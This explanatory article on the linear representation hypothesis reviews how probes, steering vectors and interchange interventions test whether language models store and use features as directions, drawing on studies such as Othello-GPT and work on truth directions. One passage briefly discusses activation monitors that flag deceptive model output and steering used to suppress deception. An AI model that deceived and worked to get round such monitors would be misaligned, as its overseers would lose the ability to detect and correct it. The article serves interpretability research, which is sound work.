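# Linear separability and non-linear causal effect: where the linear representation hypothesis breaks down in language models

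## What does the linear representation hypothesis claim?

As a language model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers that carry information such as the text's language, its mood, or whether the subject of a sentence is singular. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks store each such property along its own fixed direction in the space of these numbers, and that the strength of the property is how far the numbers extend in that direction.

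The idea is older than current language models. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found such a pattern in word embeddings, the vectors that a network assigns to single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen", as if the same offset led from male words to their female counterparts. The name of the hypothesis caught on much later. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

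People now use the name "linear representation hypothesis" for several different claims. Some are about what an observer can read from a model's internal representations, and others are about how the model's behaviour changes when someone alters those representations. Telling these claims apart requires a few technical concepts.

### Activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a vector h of d numbers, where d is usually in the thousands. We can picture h as a point in d-dimensional space.

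A layer does not replace the activation that it receives. It computes something from it and adds the result. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here Attn is the attention module, which moves information between token positions, and MLP is a small network that transforms each position separately. The MLP's input h′_ℓ is the activation after the attention module adds its output. The running total, called the residual stream, equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the activation into one score for every possible next token, and the model converts these scores into probabilities.

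### Reading an activation and changing it

The standard tool for reading a feature is the linear probe. A researcher collects activations from texts with known labels, say positive and negative film reviews, and fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that

p = σ(w·h + b)

predicts the label. The product w·h is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Geometrically, the probe places a flat boundary in activation space with one class on each side. If it does well on texts that it has not seen, the feature is linearly decodable at that layer. The language model itself plays no part in fitting the probe, and its output never enters the calculation.

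In linear steering, the researcher intervenes while the model is running by replacing the activation h with h + αv, where v is a chosen vector and α sets the strength. The remaining layers then run on the changed activation. A common choice for v is the difference-in-means direction, which is the average activation on examples with the feature minus the average on examples without it.

An interchange intervention also changes the activation, but uses values from another input. The researcher runs the model on a base input and a source input, copies part of the source's activation into the base's, and observes the output. A researcher with a theory of the model's algorithm can predict what that output should be. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) gives a toy example. A network with two hidden neurons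 takes two truth values, coded as 1 and 0, and should answer "true" only if both are true. Its weights rotate the input by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of the two values. The network then adds the neurons, subtracts 1.8, and answers "true" if the result is positive. Suppose a researcher guesses that the first neuron represents the first truth value. If the guess is right, copying that neuron from the source (true, true) into the base (false, true) should change the answer to "true". The result is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer stays "false" and the guess is wrong.

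The network does keep the two values apart, only along directions that do not line up with its neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, looks for such directions. It rotates both activations, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates back. In the notation of Lee and colleagues, the new activation is

Rᵀ[(I − Π)R h_base + ΠR h_source]

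where R is the rotation and Π selects the coordinates to swap. Gradient descent adjusts R until the output after a swap agrees with the proposed algorithm as often as possible. The share of swaps that agree is the interchange intervention accuracy, and *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) computes it on pairs held back from the search. In the toy network, rotating back by 20 degrees gives perfect agreement. The researcher has to fix the number of swapped coordinates in advance or try several. A rotation is also only one option, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS with a learnable invertible function in its place, which serves as the alignment map between activations and the variables of the algorithm.

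### The popular statement, strong and weak

Most current usage goes back to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Their version is that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. If the features present in a text have values z₁, z₂ and so on, then the activation is

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …

where aᵢ is the direction of feature i. The features themselves may be very complicated functions of the text. Only the step from feature values to activation is linear. Nor does the sum limit a model to d features. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly orthogonal. This works as long as few features are active at once, and the price is some interference between them.

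What the hypothesis claims depends on the meaning of "feature". Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They lean towards the third without insisting on it. They also point out that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be. This is a real weakness, because defining features as whatever a network stores along a direction makes the hypothesis true by definition.

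Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished two forms of the hypothesis by how many features they cover. In the weak form, some or many of the features that a network uses are directions. In the strong form, all or the vast majority are. Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, considered the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, because finding many features that fit a pattern is poor evidence that all of them do. Researchers also search with linear tools, which find linear features. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and put "is wrong" in the title. But he was referring to a broader hypothesis, which also assumes that every direction has a single meaning that humans can understand. He was sceptical of the strong form on its own too, but called it more defensible.

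Lee and colleagues observe that the weak form, by contrast, can't be refuted by any counterexample, because a defender can always reply that it covers only some features, and not the one in question. They prefer to test the hypothesis one feature at a time, in a stated model, layer and dataset.

### Storing a feature, reading it and using it

The strong and weak forms differ in how many features they cover. "Linear" can also mean different things when applied to a single feature.

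Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate storage from access. Linear storage is the sum above, in which the activation consists of feature values times fixed representation vectors aᵢ. Linear accessibility means that for each feature there is also a probe vector bᵢ that recovers its value up to a small error ε:

|bᵢ·h − zᵢ| < ε

Linear storage does not automatically make features linearly accessible, although Elhage and colleagues treated accessibility as a benefit that comes with it. Putting the sum into the probe gives bᵢ·h = z₁(bᵢ·a₁) + z₂(bᵢ·a₂) + …, so the reading for one feature includes a contribution from every other active feature whose representation vector is not orthogonal to the probe. These contributions add up when a model packs many features into few dimensions, and Garg and colleagues prove that reading all the features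 linearly takes more dimensions than storing them alone.

Even when both conditions hold, the vector that stores a feature and the vector that reads it can differ. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature in a plane. For example, suppose the model stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). These vectors are 45 degrees apart, so a probe along (1, 0) would also respond to "happy". The probe (1, −1) reads "cat" perfectly because it is orthogonal to the "happy" vector. But it makes a poor steering vector, because adding it to an activation adds two units of "cat" and removes one unit of "happy".

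Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that this mismatch is general. A probe and a steering vector are both lists of d numbers, but mathematically they are different kinds of object, and they change differently when the units change. If we multiply the first coordinate of every activation by ten, and divide the next layer's weights on that coordinate by ten, the network computes exactly what it did before. But a steering vector (1, 1) has to become (10, 1) to have the same effect, and a probe (1, 1) has to become (0.1, 1) to give the same reading. The two vectors were parallel before the change and are almost 80 degrees apart after it. The angle between a probe and a steering vector therefore depends on how we choose to measure angles, and the hypothesis does not specify a choice. Yao and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a family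 of claims.

The remaining distinction, between the formation of a representation and its use, matters most for language models. Lee and colleagues define formation as whether a feature becomes linearly decodable in the activation computed from the input, and use as whether later layers depend on that representation to produce an answer. A probe tests only formation, so testing use requires an intervention.

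The effect of steering has to be measured in the model's output, because a probe's reading can rise even when steering has no effect on the rest of the model. If v·h is the reading of a feature, adding αv to h changes it to v·h + α‖v‖², as Lee and colleagues show in an appendix. The increase is proportional to α by arithmetic alone, for every vector v at every layer.

### From separable classes to a linear causal effect

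These distinctions suggest a ladder of claims about a single feature, where each step keeps the earlier ones and adds a condition:

1. The classes are linearly separable. Some w and b exist such that w·h + b is positive whenever the feature is present and negative whenever it is absent.
2. One consistent direction carries the feature. If two inputs differ only in this feature, the difference between their activations is a positive multiple of the same vector v, whichever pair of inputs one picks.
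3. Moving along v changes the output in proportion, and does so from any starting activation. If y(h) is a number that measures the relevant behaviour, then y(h + αv) = y(h) + cα, with the same non-zero constant c for every h.

A feature has a linear causal effect if it meets the last condition. The log-odds between two possible next tokens is a sensible choice for y, because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1 and would hide a proportional effect. No real network can satisfy the equation for unlimited α, since a large enough push takes the activation far from anything the model normally produces. In practice, an effect counts as linear if the equation holds roughly over the activations and values of α that matter.

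It does hold at the very end of a transformer. Each token's score there is the dot product of h with a fixed vector u for that token, so the log-odds of token 1 against token 0 are h·(u₁ − u₀), as Lee and colleagues derive in discussing earlier theoretical work. Adding αv shifts the log-odds by αv·(u₁ − u₀), whatever h was (leaving aside the rescaling that many models apply just before this step). This isn't guaranteed earlier in the network, because non-linear attention and MLP layers lie between the intervention and the output.

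A sketch in two dimensions shows how far separability falls short. Let the horizontal coordinate of each activation be +1 when a text has the feature and −1 when it does not, and let the vertical coordinate hold some unrelated property of the context, anywhere from −1 to 1. A vertical line separates the classes without error. Any two texts that differ only in the feature differ by exactly (2, 0), so the direction is perfectly consistent as well. What happens when someone adds α to the horizontal coordinate depends entirely on what the later layers compute:

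- If the output is the horizontal coordinate, it rises by α from every starting point. This is a linear causal effect.
- If the output is the vertical coordinate, nothing happens. The direction is inert, even though a probe along it is never wrong.
- If the output is the product of the two coordinates, it changes by α times the vertical coordinate. The same push raises the output in one context and lowers it in another.
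- If the output is the horizontal coordinate with negative values cut off at zero, a text without the feature shows no change until α exceeds 1, and a proportional one after that.

The activations are identical in all four cases, so no probe, however accurate, could tell them apart.

Separability does not guarantee a consistent direction. If the texts without the feature sit at (−1, 0), and the texts with it sit at (1, 5) in one context and (1, −5) in another, a vertical line separates the classes, but the two differences point in very different directions. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, found something similar in 46 vision models. Within one family of images, such as handwritten digits or photographs of raised fingers, the change from "two" to "three" had a detectable direction in every case, but the direction matched across families better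 than chance in only 46.9% of cases. For the change from "dry" to "wet", the figures were 97.8% and 18.3%. A direction estimated on one kind of input can therefore fail to carry over to another, though these numbers may not transfer to language models, because images of the same concept can look far more different from each other than texts do.

*Representation Without Control* (2026) reports that a probe on a Gemma language model could detect whether a prompt described a gain or loss as already realised, but steering along the probe's direction failed to control the model's answers about wagers and risk.

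Separability is still some evidence that a feature can be steered. Across 36 datasets, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering worked better where the two classes were further apart along the difference-in-means line. This is a more demanding measure than the accuracy of a freely fitted probe because it uses separation along the steering direction itself. But the result is a correlation across datasets, so there could still be many individual features that separate well and do not steer.

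### Why linearity was expected, and what depends on it

The main theoretical reason to expect features to be directions is that attention heads and MLPs both start by multiplying the activation by weight matrices. Each neuron in an MLP computes a weighted sum w·h + b and then applies a simple non-linear function to it. If an earlier layer has stored a feature along a direction, a neuron in the next layer with suitable weights can pick it out in one step. With a non-linear code, the model would need extra layers to unpack the feature first. Elhage and colleagues grant that such codes are possible but suspect that they are usually inefficient. They add two further reasons to expect directions. A neuron that matches a pattern fires more strongly the better the match, which gives a graded value along a direction. Features with separate directions may also help a network generalise, since what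 it learns about one feature can carry over to new combinations.

These are good reasons to expect features that a layer can read linearly, but much weaker reasons to expect linear causal effects. A layer applies a non-linear function right after computing the weighted sum, and many more layers follow.

The gap matters in practice because many tools assume linearity. Linear probes rely on access along a line, and steering relies on an effect along one. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes the linear assumption as the basis of most steering methods. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, rely on both linear storage and linear access, since they detect each feature with a weighted sum and rebuild the activation by adding directions. In the literature that Lee and colleagues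 surveyed, nearly forty works invoke the hypothesis to justify a method, while eleven report supporting examples and six report counterexamples.

Different uses require stronger or weaker versions of the hypothesis. A monitor that flags deceptive text from a model's activations needs only classes that stay linearly separable on the inputs it will receive. Suppressing deception by steering requires that the intervention have a predictable causal effect on the model's output. The proposal to list all of a model's features and check each for danger, which Smith finds in *Toy Models of Superposition* and later work, requires something close to the strong form, because the list would omit any feature that is not a direction.

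## What is the evidence that language models store and use features as directions?

The arithmetic with "king" and "queen" was the first well-known evidence for directions, but it did not generalise well. GloVe, a popular set of word embeddings from 2014, reached 75% accuracy on early analogy tests but less than 30% on a larger test set from 2016, as Lee and colleagues recount. Embeddings of this kind also give a word the same vector in every sentence. Better evidence comes from activations inside transformers, where researchers can read a feature and change it. One of the first detailed cases was a model trained on a board game.

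### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line between two of the player's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer with 8 layers and 512-dimensional activations on 20 million random legal games, each written as a list of moves. The model, Othello-GPT, never saw the rules or a board, but it learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01%. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% for a version whose training data left out every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

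Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of tiles wrong at every layer, compared with about 27% on a network with random weights. A non-linear probe, which was a small neural network, reduced the error to 1.7%. To test whether the model used this information, they adjusted its activations by gradient descent until the non-linear probe's output matched a board with one disc changed. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the new board. The model appeared to use a non-linear representation of the board.

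In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes had been less accurate because of how the discs were labelled. They used the same model but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", from the viewpoint of the player about to move, instead of black or white. This raised the accuracy of linear probes from at most 75% to 99% by the middle of the network.

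A linear probe can't recover a disc's colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is, even if the model stores both along directions. Let s be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when s·t is +1 and white when it is −1, but a linear probe can only add s and t, not multiply them. It can still identify empty tiles. About half the tiles are empty on average over a game, so a probe that identifies these and guesses the colour of every disc should be right about 75% of the time, which is almost exactly the accuracy Nanda and colleagues measured.

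The new labels also passed a causal test, which matters because the hypothesis would be hard to refute if researchers could keep relabeling a feature until they found something linear. Nanda and colleagues took 1,000 positions and added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" vector for one tile to the residual stream. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors without the intervention and 0.10 with it, compared with 0.12 for the non-linear edits. Adding the "empty" vector to erase a disc reduced the average from 2.73 errors to 0.02.

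They also traced some of these directions to the model's weights. Attention heads in the first layer record which tiles the players have used, and the vector they write for a tile points almost opposite to that tile's "empty" direction (average cosine −0.86). Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's.

This is about as complete a case as the literature offers, since it covers reading, steering and part of the mechanism. But steering worked only when Nanda and colleagues edited several layers, perhaps because later layers still had access to unedited information from earlier ones. They also tested whether a push of a chosen size produced the right moves, which is a weaker test than whether the output changes in proportion to the push.

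*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a follow-up on smaller Othello models, showed that linear probes can read information from a model that the model does not use. The probes read the board from a one-layer model about as well as from the first layer of the eight-layer model. But the one-layer model did not use this information to choose its moves, while a four-layer model did.

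### The causal inner product

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) tried to show why reading and steering should be connected in language models. They distinguished three senses of "linear representation": a concept corresponds to one direction, a linear probe can measure it, and adding a vector can change it. They defined a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender.

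Their argument starts from the model's last step, where the score of each token is h·u, with h the final activation and u the token's output vector. Suppose the differences u_queen − u_king, u_woman − u_man and so on are all positive multiples of one vector, w_gender. This is the first sense. The second follows at once, because the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are

h·(u_queen − u_king) = a(h·w_gender), with a > 0.

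So w_gender works as a linear probe for the gender of the next word, and only the scale a depends on the pair.

For the third sense, consider two contexts that differ only in the gender they call for, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Let v_gender be the direction from the first activation to the second. The move changes the odds of "queen" against "king" but leaves the odds of "King" against "king" alone, since capitalisation has nothing to do with gender. By the formula above, this means

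v_gender·w_gender > 0 and v_gender·w_capital = 0.

Adding v_gender to any final activation therefore raises the log-odds of the female word and leaves capitalisation unchanged.

The probe w_gender and the steering vector v_gender are generally different vectors. Park and colleagues connect them with a new way of measuring angles, the causal inner product, which replaces the ordinary product of two probes, w·w′, with wᵀMw′. They choose the positive definite matrix M so that this new product is zero for any two concepts that can vary independently. Mw_gender then has a zero ordinary product with w_capital and a positive one with w_gender, which are the properties that define v_gender. If there are enough independent concepts to span the space, only one direction has these properties, so v_gender must be a multiple of Mw_gender.

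For example, if w_gender is (1, 0) and w_capital is (1, 1), adding (1, 0) to an activation raises both readings by 1. The matrix M with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) makes the two probes orthogonal in the new sense, and Mw_gender is (1, −1). Adding this vector raises the gender reading by 1 and leaves the capitalisation reading unchanged.

In practice nobody can collect the thousands of independent concepts needed to work out M, so Park and colleagues assume that independent concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. They therefore use the inverse of the covariance matrix of the output vectors as M, though they note that the assumption allows other choices.

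They tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, including verb forms, gender and pairs of languages. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the differences between paired words lined up with a common direction much better than the differences between random words did. A French-to-Spanish direction, computed only from word pairs, also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text. They then tested steering on prompts such as "Long live the". Adding the gender vector steadily raised the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and barely affected capitalisation.

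The proof covers only the last layer, where a proportional effect on the log-odds is guaranteed anyway, so the steady rise under steering is expected. The theory doesn't address interventions in earlier layers.

The evidence from angles also has a problem. Park and colleagues found that most pairs of independent concepts were nearly orthogonal under their inner product. According to Lee and colleagues, Golechha and Nandi objected in 2024 that random concepts in high-dimensional spaces are also nearly orthogonal. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is typically around 1/√d, or about 0.016 for this model's 4,096 dimensions. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* extends the criticism to later work on categories and hierarchies and finds the same geometry in settings where it should not occur.

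I think the objection applies to more than the angles, because the side effect of gender steering on capitalisation is v_gender·w_capital, which is the causal inner product of the two concepts.

Random directions would therefore also produce the small side effects seen in the steering test. The stronger evidence is that the word pairs agreed with each other more than a random baseline, and that the French-to-Spanish direction worked on text that wasn't used to construct it.

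### Directions in the middle layers

Although the theory concerns the last layer, experiments usually find the clearest linear structure earlier in the network. Lee and colleagues call this an open problem. Their survey includes these examples:

| Feature | Models | Where the result was clearest | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-2 small, Pythia | Middle layers | Reading and steering |
| Location of places, release dates of works | Llama 2, Pythia | From about halfway | Reading |
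| Political perspective | Llama 2, Mistral, Vicuna | Middle layers | Reading and steering |
| Refusal, sycophancy, truthfulness and others | Qwen 2.5, Llama 2 | Layer 15 of 28 | Reading and steering |
| The Golden Gate Bridge | Claude 3 Sonnet | Middle layers | Steering, along a direction from a sparse autoencoder |

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, compared linear and non-linear probes on 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, in six languages. The probes had to identify either a word's inflection, such as past tense or plural, or its lexeme, the base word that "walk" and "walked" share. For English inflection, linear probes were roughly 90% to 100% accurate in all layers. For lexemes, their accuracy started at 80% to 100% and declined with depth, most sharply in Turkish, where it fell from 95% to 25%.

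Non-linear probes did only slightly better on lexemes. To check whether probes were just memorising words, Li and Subramani gave each word form a random label and trained the same probes on those labels. They then subtracted the accuracy on random labels from the accuracy on real ones. The difference was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection and close to zero for lexemes, so even the high lexeme accuracy in early layers may be largely due to memorisation. Linear probes scored higher than non-linear ones on this measure, which is good evidence that inflection is linearly decodable and that a more flexible probe adds little.

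Their steering experiment is much weaker evidence. They added difference-in-means vectors to activations and measured the effect with their own linear classifier rather than the model's output. Adding such a vector raises the classifier's score by arithmetic alone, so a large enough vector will change its classification whether or not the model uses the direction.

### Birth years and other numbers

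Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, asked Llama 2 models for numbers such as a person's birth year or a town's population. They recorded the activation at the last token of the name, about 30% of the way through the network, and looked for the few directions that best predicted the model's own answer, whether or not it was correct. In the 13-billion-parameter model, seven directions in the 5,120-dimensional activation space explained 91% of the variance in its birth-year answers. Elevation was the hardest of the six properties to predict, with 43% of the variance explained.

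Next, they moved the activations of 100 new names along one direction at a time, across five layers and up to four tokens. The unedited model correctly gave 1902 as Karl Popper's birth year. Pushing one way produced later years, up to 2012, and pushing the other way produced earlier ones. They measured the effect with rank correlation, which is 1 if a larger push always gives a larger answer. The correlation averaged 0.84 for birth year, 0.88 for elevation and 0.55 for longitude.

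Elevation was thus the hardest property to read but among the easiest to steer, while longitude was easy to read and hard to steer. Longitude may be a special case because it wraps around at 180 degrees. The same mismatch appeared among the directions for a single property. When steering Popper's birth year, the most predictive direction had a rank correlation of 0.91, and the fifth most predictive had 0.98.

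A high rank correlation doesn't require a proportional effect, and the effect here was far from proportional. When Heinzerling and Inui pushed the model's representation of Zittau, a German town, towards a higher population, the model's answer jumped from 40,000 to 10 million at the first step and eventually reached 7.5 billion. They concluded that the representation was monotonic but not linear along this direction. The directions also affected properties other than the intended one. Pushing along the birth-year direction shifted death years too, with a correlation of 0.68. This is partly expected, because people born later tend to die later, but side effects on other properties were also large.

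### Which facts can a model recall linearly?

Many facts link a subject to one of many possible answers, such as a musician to an instrument. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a linear formula could replace the layers that retrieve such an answer. If s is the subject's activation in a middle layer and o is the final activation from which the model predicts the answer, the formula is

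o ≈ Ws + b

with one matrix W and one vector b for each relation. They did not train W as a probe. They computed how the model's own output changes with small changes in s, averaged this over eight examples, and multiplied the result by a constant because it underestimated the size of the change.

Under the formula, an answer with output vector u has the score u·(Ws + b), where s is the subject's activation. This equals (Wᵀu)·s plus a constant, so each possible answer has its own direction, Wᵀu, in the space of subject activations. A simpler formula that only adds a fixed vector to s, like the offset between "king" and "queen", did worse.

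Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. For 48% of the relations, the linear formula gave the same answer as the full model for most subjects. For companies and their chief executives, no linear method matched the model more than 6% of the time, even though GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies. The model evidently retrieves some facts in a way that these linear methods don't capture.

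They also used the formula for steering. To make the model output "guitar" as Miles Davis's instrument, they computed which change in s should turn the final activation for "trumpet" into the one for "guitar", and applied it. When they chose the layer and other settings that gave the best edits, the success of the edits correlated strongly across relations (0.84) with how well the formula matched the model. The correlation was weaker when they chose the settings that gave the best match.

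Another experiment compared what the activations contained with what the model output. Each prompt repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, to make GPT-J output it. The model's top answer was correct in 2% of these cases, while the linear formula, applied to the subject's activation, gave the correct answer in 54%.

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) linked whether a relation is linear to the model's training data. As Lee and colleagues describe the results, linear formulas tended to work in GPT-J and OLMo 7B when the subject and answer often appeared together in training text, as countries and capitals do, and to fail for rarer pairs, such as companies and chief executives. This is a correlation, and it is still unknown whether frequency causes the linear structure or whether other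 factors also matter.

Later, *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that for relations between word forms, the matrix W alone works nearly as well as W and b together, but it did not test whether this carries over to causal effects. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained linear maps on more examples per relation and measured how highly they ranked the correct answer among all tokens. On a scale where 1 means the correct answer always comes first, the best layers averaged 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for facts about films. These scores do not show that the model uses a linear formula, because a trained map can find information that the model retrieves differently.

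### How a truth direction can form

Several studies have found that a linear probe can separate true statements from false ones in language models. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) proposed that training produces a direction separating the two because false statements tend to appear near other false statements, so a model that detects one can better predict the text that follows. In a collection of labelled news articles, two statements from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected if falsehoods were spread at random.

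They built a toy version of this situation in which each training example has the form x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are their attributes, such as "France" and "Paris". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model can predict y′ better if it infers from the first pair whether the attributes are correct.

A transformer with one layer learned to do this by comparing the attribute it had memorised with the one in the text. Let e be the vectors for input tokens and u the vectors for output tokens. Let g(x) be the correct attribute of x, and let x* be the subject to which y really belongs. After attention combines the first two tokens, the activation contains

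−α₁e_x + α₂e_x* + β₁u_g(x) − β₂u_y

where the α's and β's are positive numbers. If the statement is true, then x* = x and y = g(x), so the terms largely cancel. If it is false, they do not, and the activation is longer.

The model then rescales every activation to the same length. This shrinks the activations for false statements more, so any component that all examples share, such as the marker for a token's position, ends up larger after a true statement. A linear probe can detect this difference. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without the rescaling step, no linear probe could separate true from false at the token y in this model. The rescaling also makes the model more confident in the memorised answer for x′ after a true statement, so the model uses the same signal as the probe.

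In a related model, where all the weights were trained and 99% of the examples were true, memorisation took about 1,000 training batches. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches. Small transformers trained on pairs of natural-language sentences went through the same two phases.

Ravfogel and colleagues do not expect large language models to use exactly this mechanism, but they tested some of its predictions on Llama 3 8B with statements about which languages people speak. A linear probe separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. The correct answer to a question was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Steering along the difference-in-means direction at layer 11 tended to make the correct answer more likely, even after false sentences. The steering test used one relation and one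 steering strength, so it supports a causal role for the direction but does not show that its effect is linear.

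## Why can a linear probe find a direction that the model does not use?

The strongest evidence for linear directions comes from experiments that both read a feature and steer the model with it. Many studies only read the feature, which does not show that the model uses the direction. A linear probe can be accurate even on a network that has learned nothing. On a trained network, a probe can also find a direction that barely affects the output, even when another direction for the same feature does affect it.

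### Accurate probes on untrained networks

A network needs no training at all for a linear probe to succeed, as Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* Each neuron in a network with random weights computes a different non-linear function of the input. A probe takes a weighted sum of these functions. If there are enough of them, some weighted sum comes close to almost any smooth quantity, much as enough waves of different lengths can add up to almost any curve. More precisely, let z(x) be the quantity to read from the input x, and f(x) the activations of a random network. Under mild conditions on z, for any error ε > 0 a wide enough network will almost certainly have a matrix W with

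E‖W f(x) − z(x)‖² ≤ ε

where E is the average over inputs. The proof never assumes that the network has learned anything about z.

The result holds for "wide enough" networks, and in a simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, a width of about 100 was enough. They drew pairs of numbers from a square, passed them through 256 fixed random waves, and fed the output to a small network. They then used a linear probe to recover the original pair. At that width, the probe explained nearly all the variance on networks with random weights, and did as well as on networks trained for the task. An untrained network performs no task, so it has no use for the two numbers.

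To tell the networks apart, Kutluozen and colleagues ran the regression in reverse. They predicted the activations from the pair of numbers and computed the share of the activations' total variance that this explained:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f(x) − W z(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E f(x)‖²

Here W and the constant vector μ are chosen to give the best fit. At a width of 1,024, the share was 0.99 for networks trained with a strong penalty on large weights, 0.78 for networks trained without the penalty, and about 0.2 for random networks. An ordinary probe was nearly perfect on all three kinds of network. In the networks trained with the penalty, the activations lay on an almost flat sheet, so the two numbers determined the activations almost completely. In the random networks, the sheet also curved in directions that the probe ignored.

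A few factors can't explain all the variance of a representation with many dimensions. A linear function of r independent factors covers at most r dimensions, so it can explain at most as much variance as the top r principal components. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore divide the score by this maximum.

The pretrained models tested were vision models, not language models. The main one, DINOv3-B/16, turns an image into 768 numbers. On computer-drawn scenes with four people and two animals, linear probes explained 88% of the variance in the positions of these figures. The same architecture with random weights gave 33%, or 66% with a better-tuned probe. At this width, random features can therefore account for much of a probe's success but not all. The reverse test separated the pretrained and random models more sharply, at 18% and 2%. For one of the two drawing styles, the pretrained model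 reached 35% of the ceiling and the random one 5%.

A low score on the reverse test doesn't show that a model does not use a feature. The test measures how much of the variance a feature accounts for, and any single feature can account for only a little in a language model that stores thousands of them in superposition. Kutluozen and colleagues also note that a feature stored along a curve scores low even if the network stores it faithfully. For language models, it is more useful to compare each probe with one trained on a random network, as Li and colleagues did with Othello-GPT.

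### Control tasks and amnesic probing

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that a probe might learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's representations. To measure this, they introduced control tasks, the random-label check that Li and Subramani later used. They studied probes that identified each word's part of speech in ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard.

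A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. The linear probe's selectivity was 26.0 points and the neural network's was 4.5, though their accuracy on the real labels was almost the same. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but 5.4 points less selective.

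Control tasks can expose a probe that memorises, but they can't show whether the model uses what the probe reads. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) tracked selectivity over the training of two Pythia models. They also measured how sensitive the models' next-token loss was to small changes along the probe's directions, compared with those of a control probe. Selectivity mostly rose and then stayed high. For parts of speech, sensitivity peaked within the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and then declined, though it stayed above the control. The two measures clearly track different things, although Wang and colleagues warn that sensitivity to small changes is not evidence that the model relies on a feature.

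A more direct test is to remove the feature and see whether the model gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, which predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear classifier to read a property from the last layer, projected the classifier's directions out of the activations, and trained a new classifier on what was left. They repeated this until no linear classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the remaining activations. Since removing any directions can do damage, they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

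BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal, because in this experiment it could see the word that it had to predict.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
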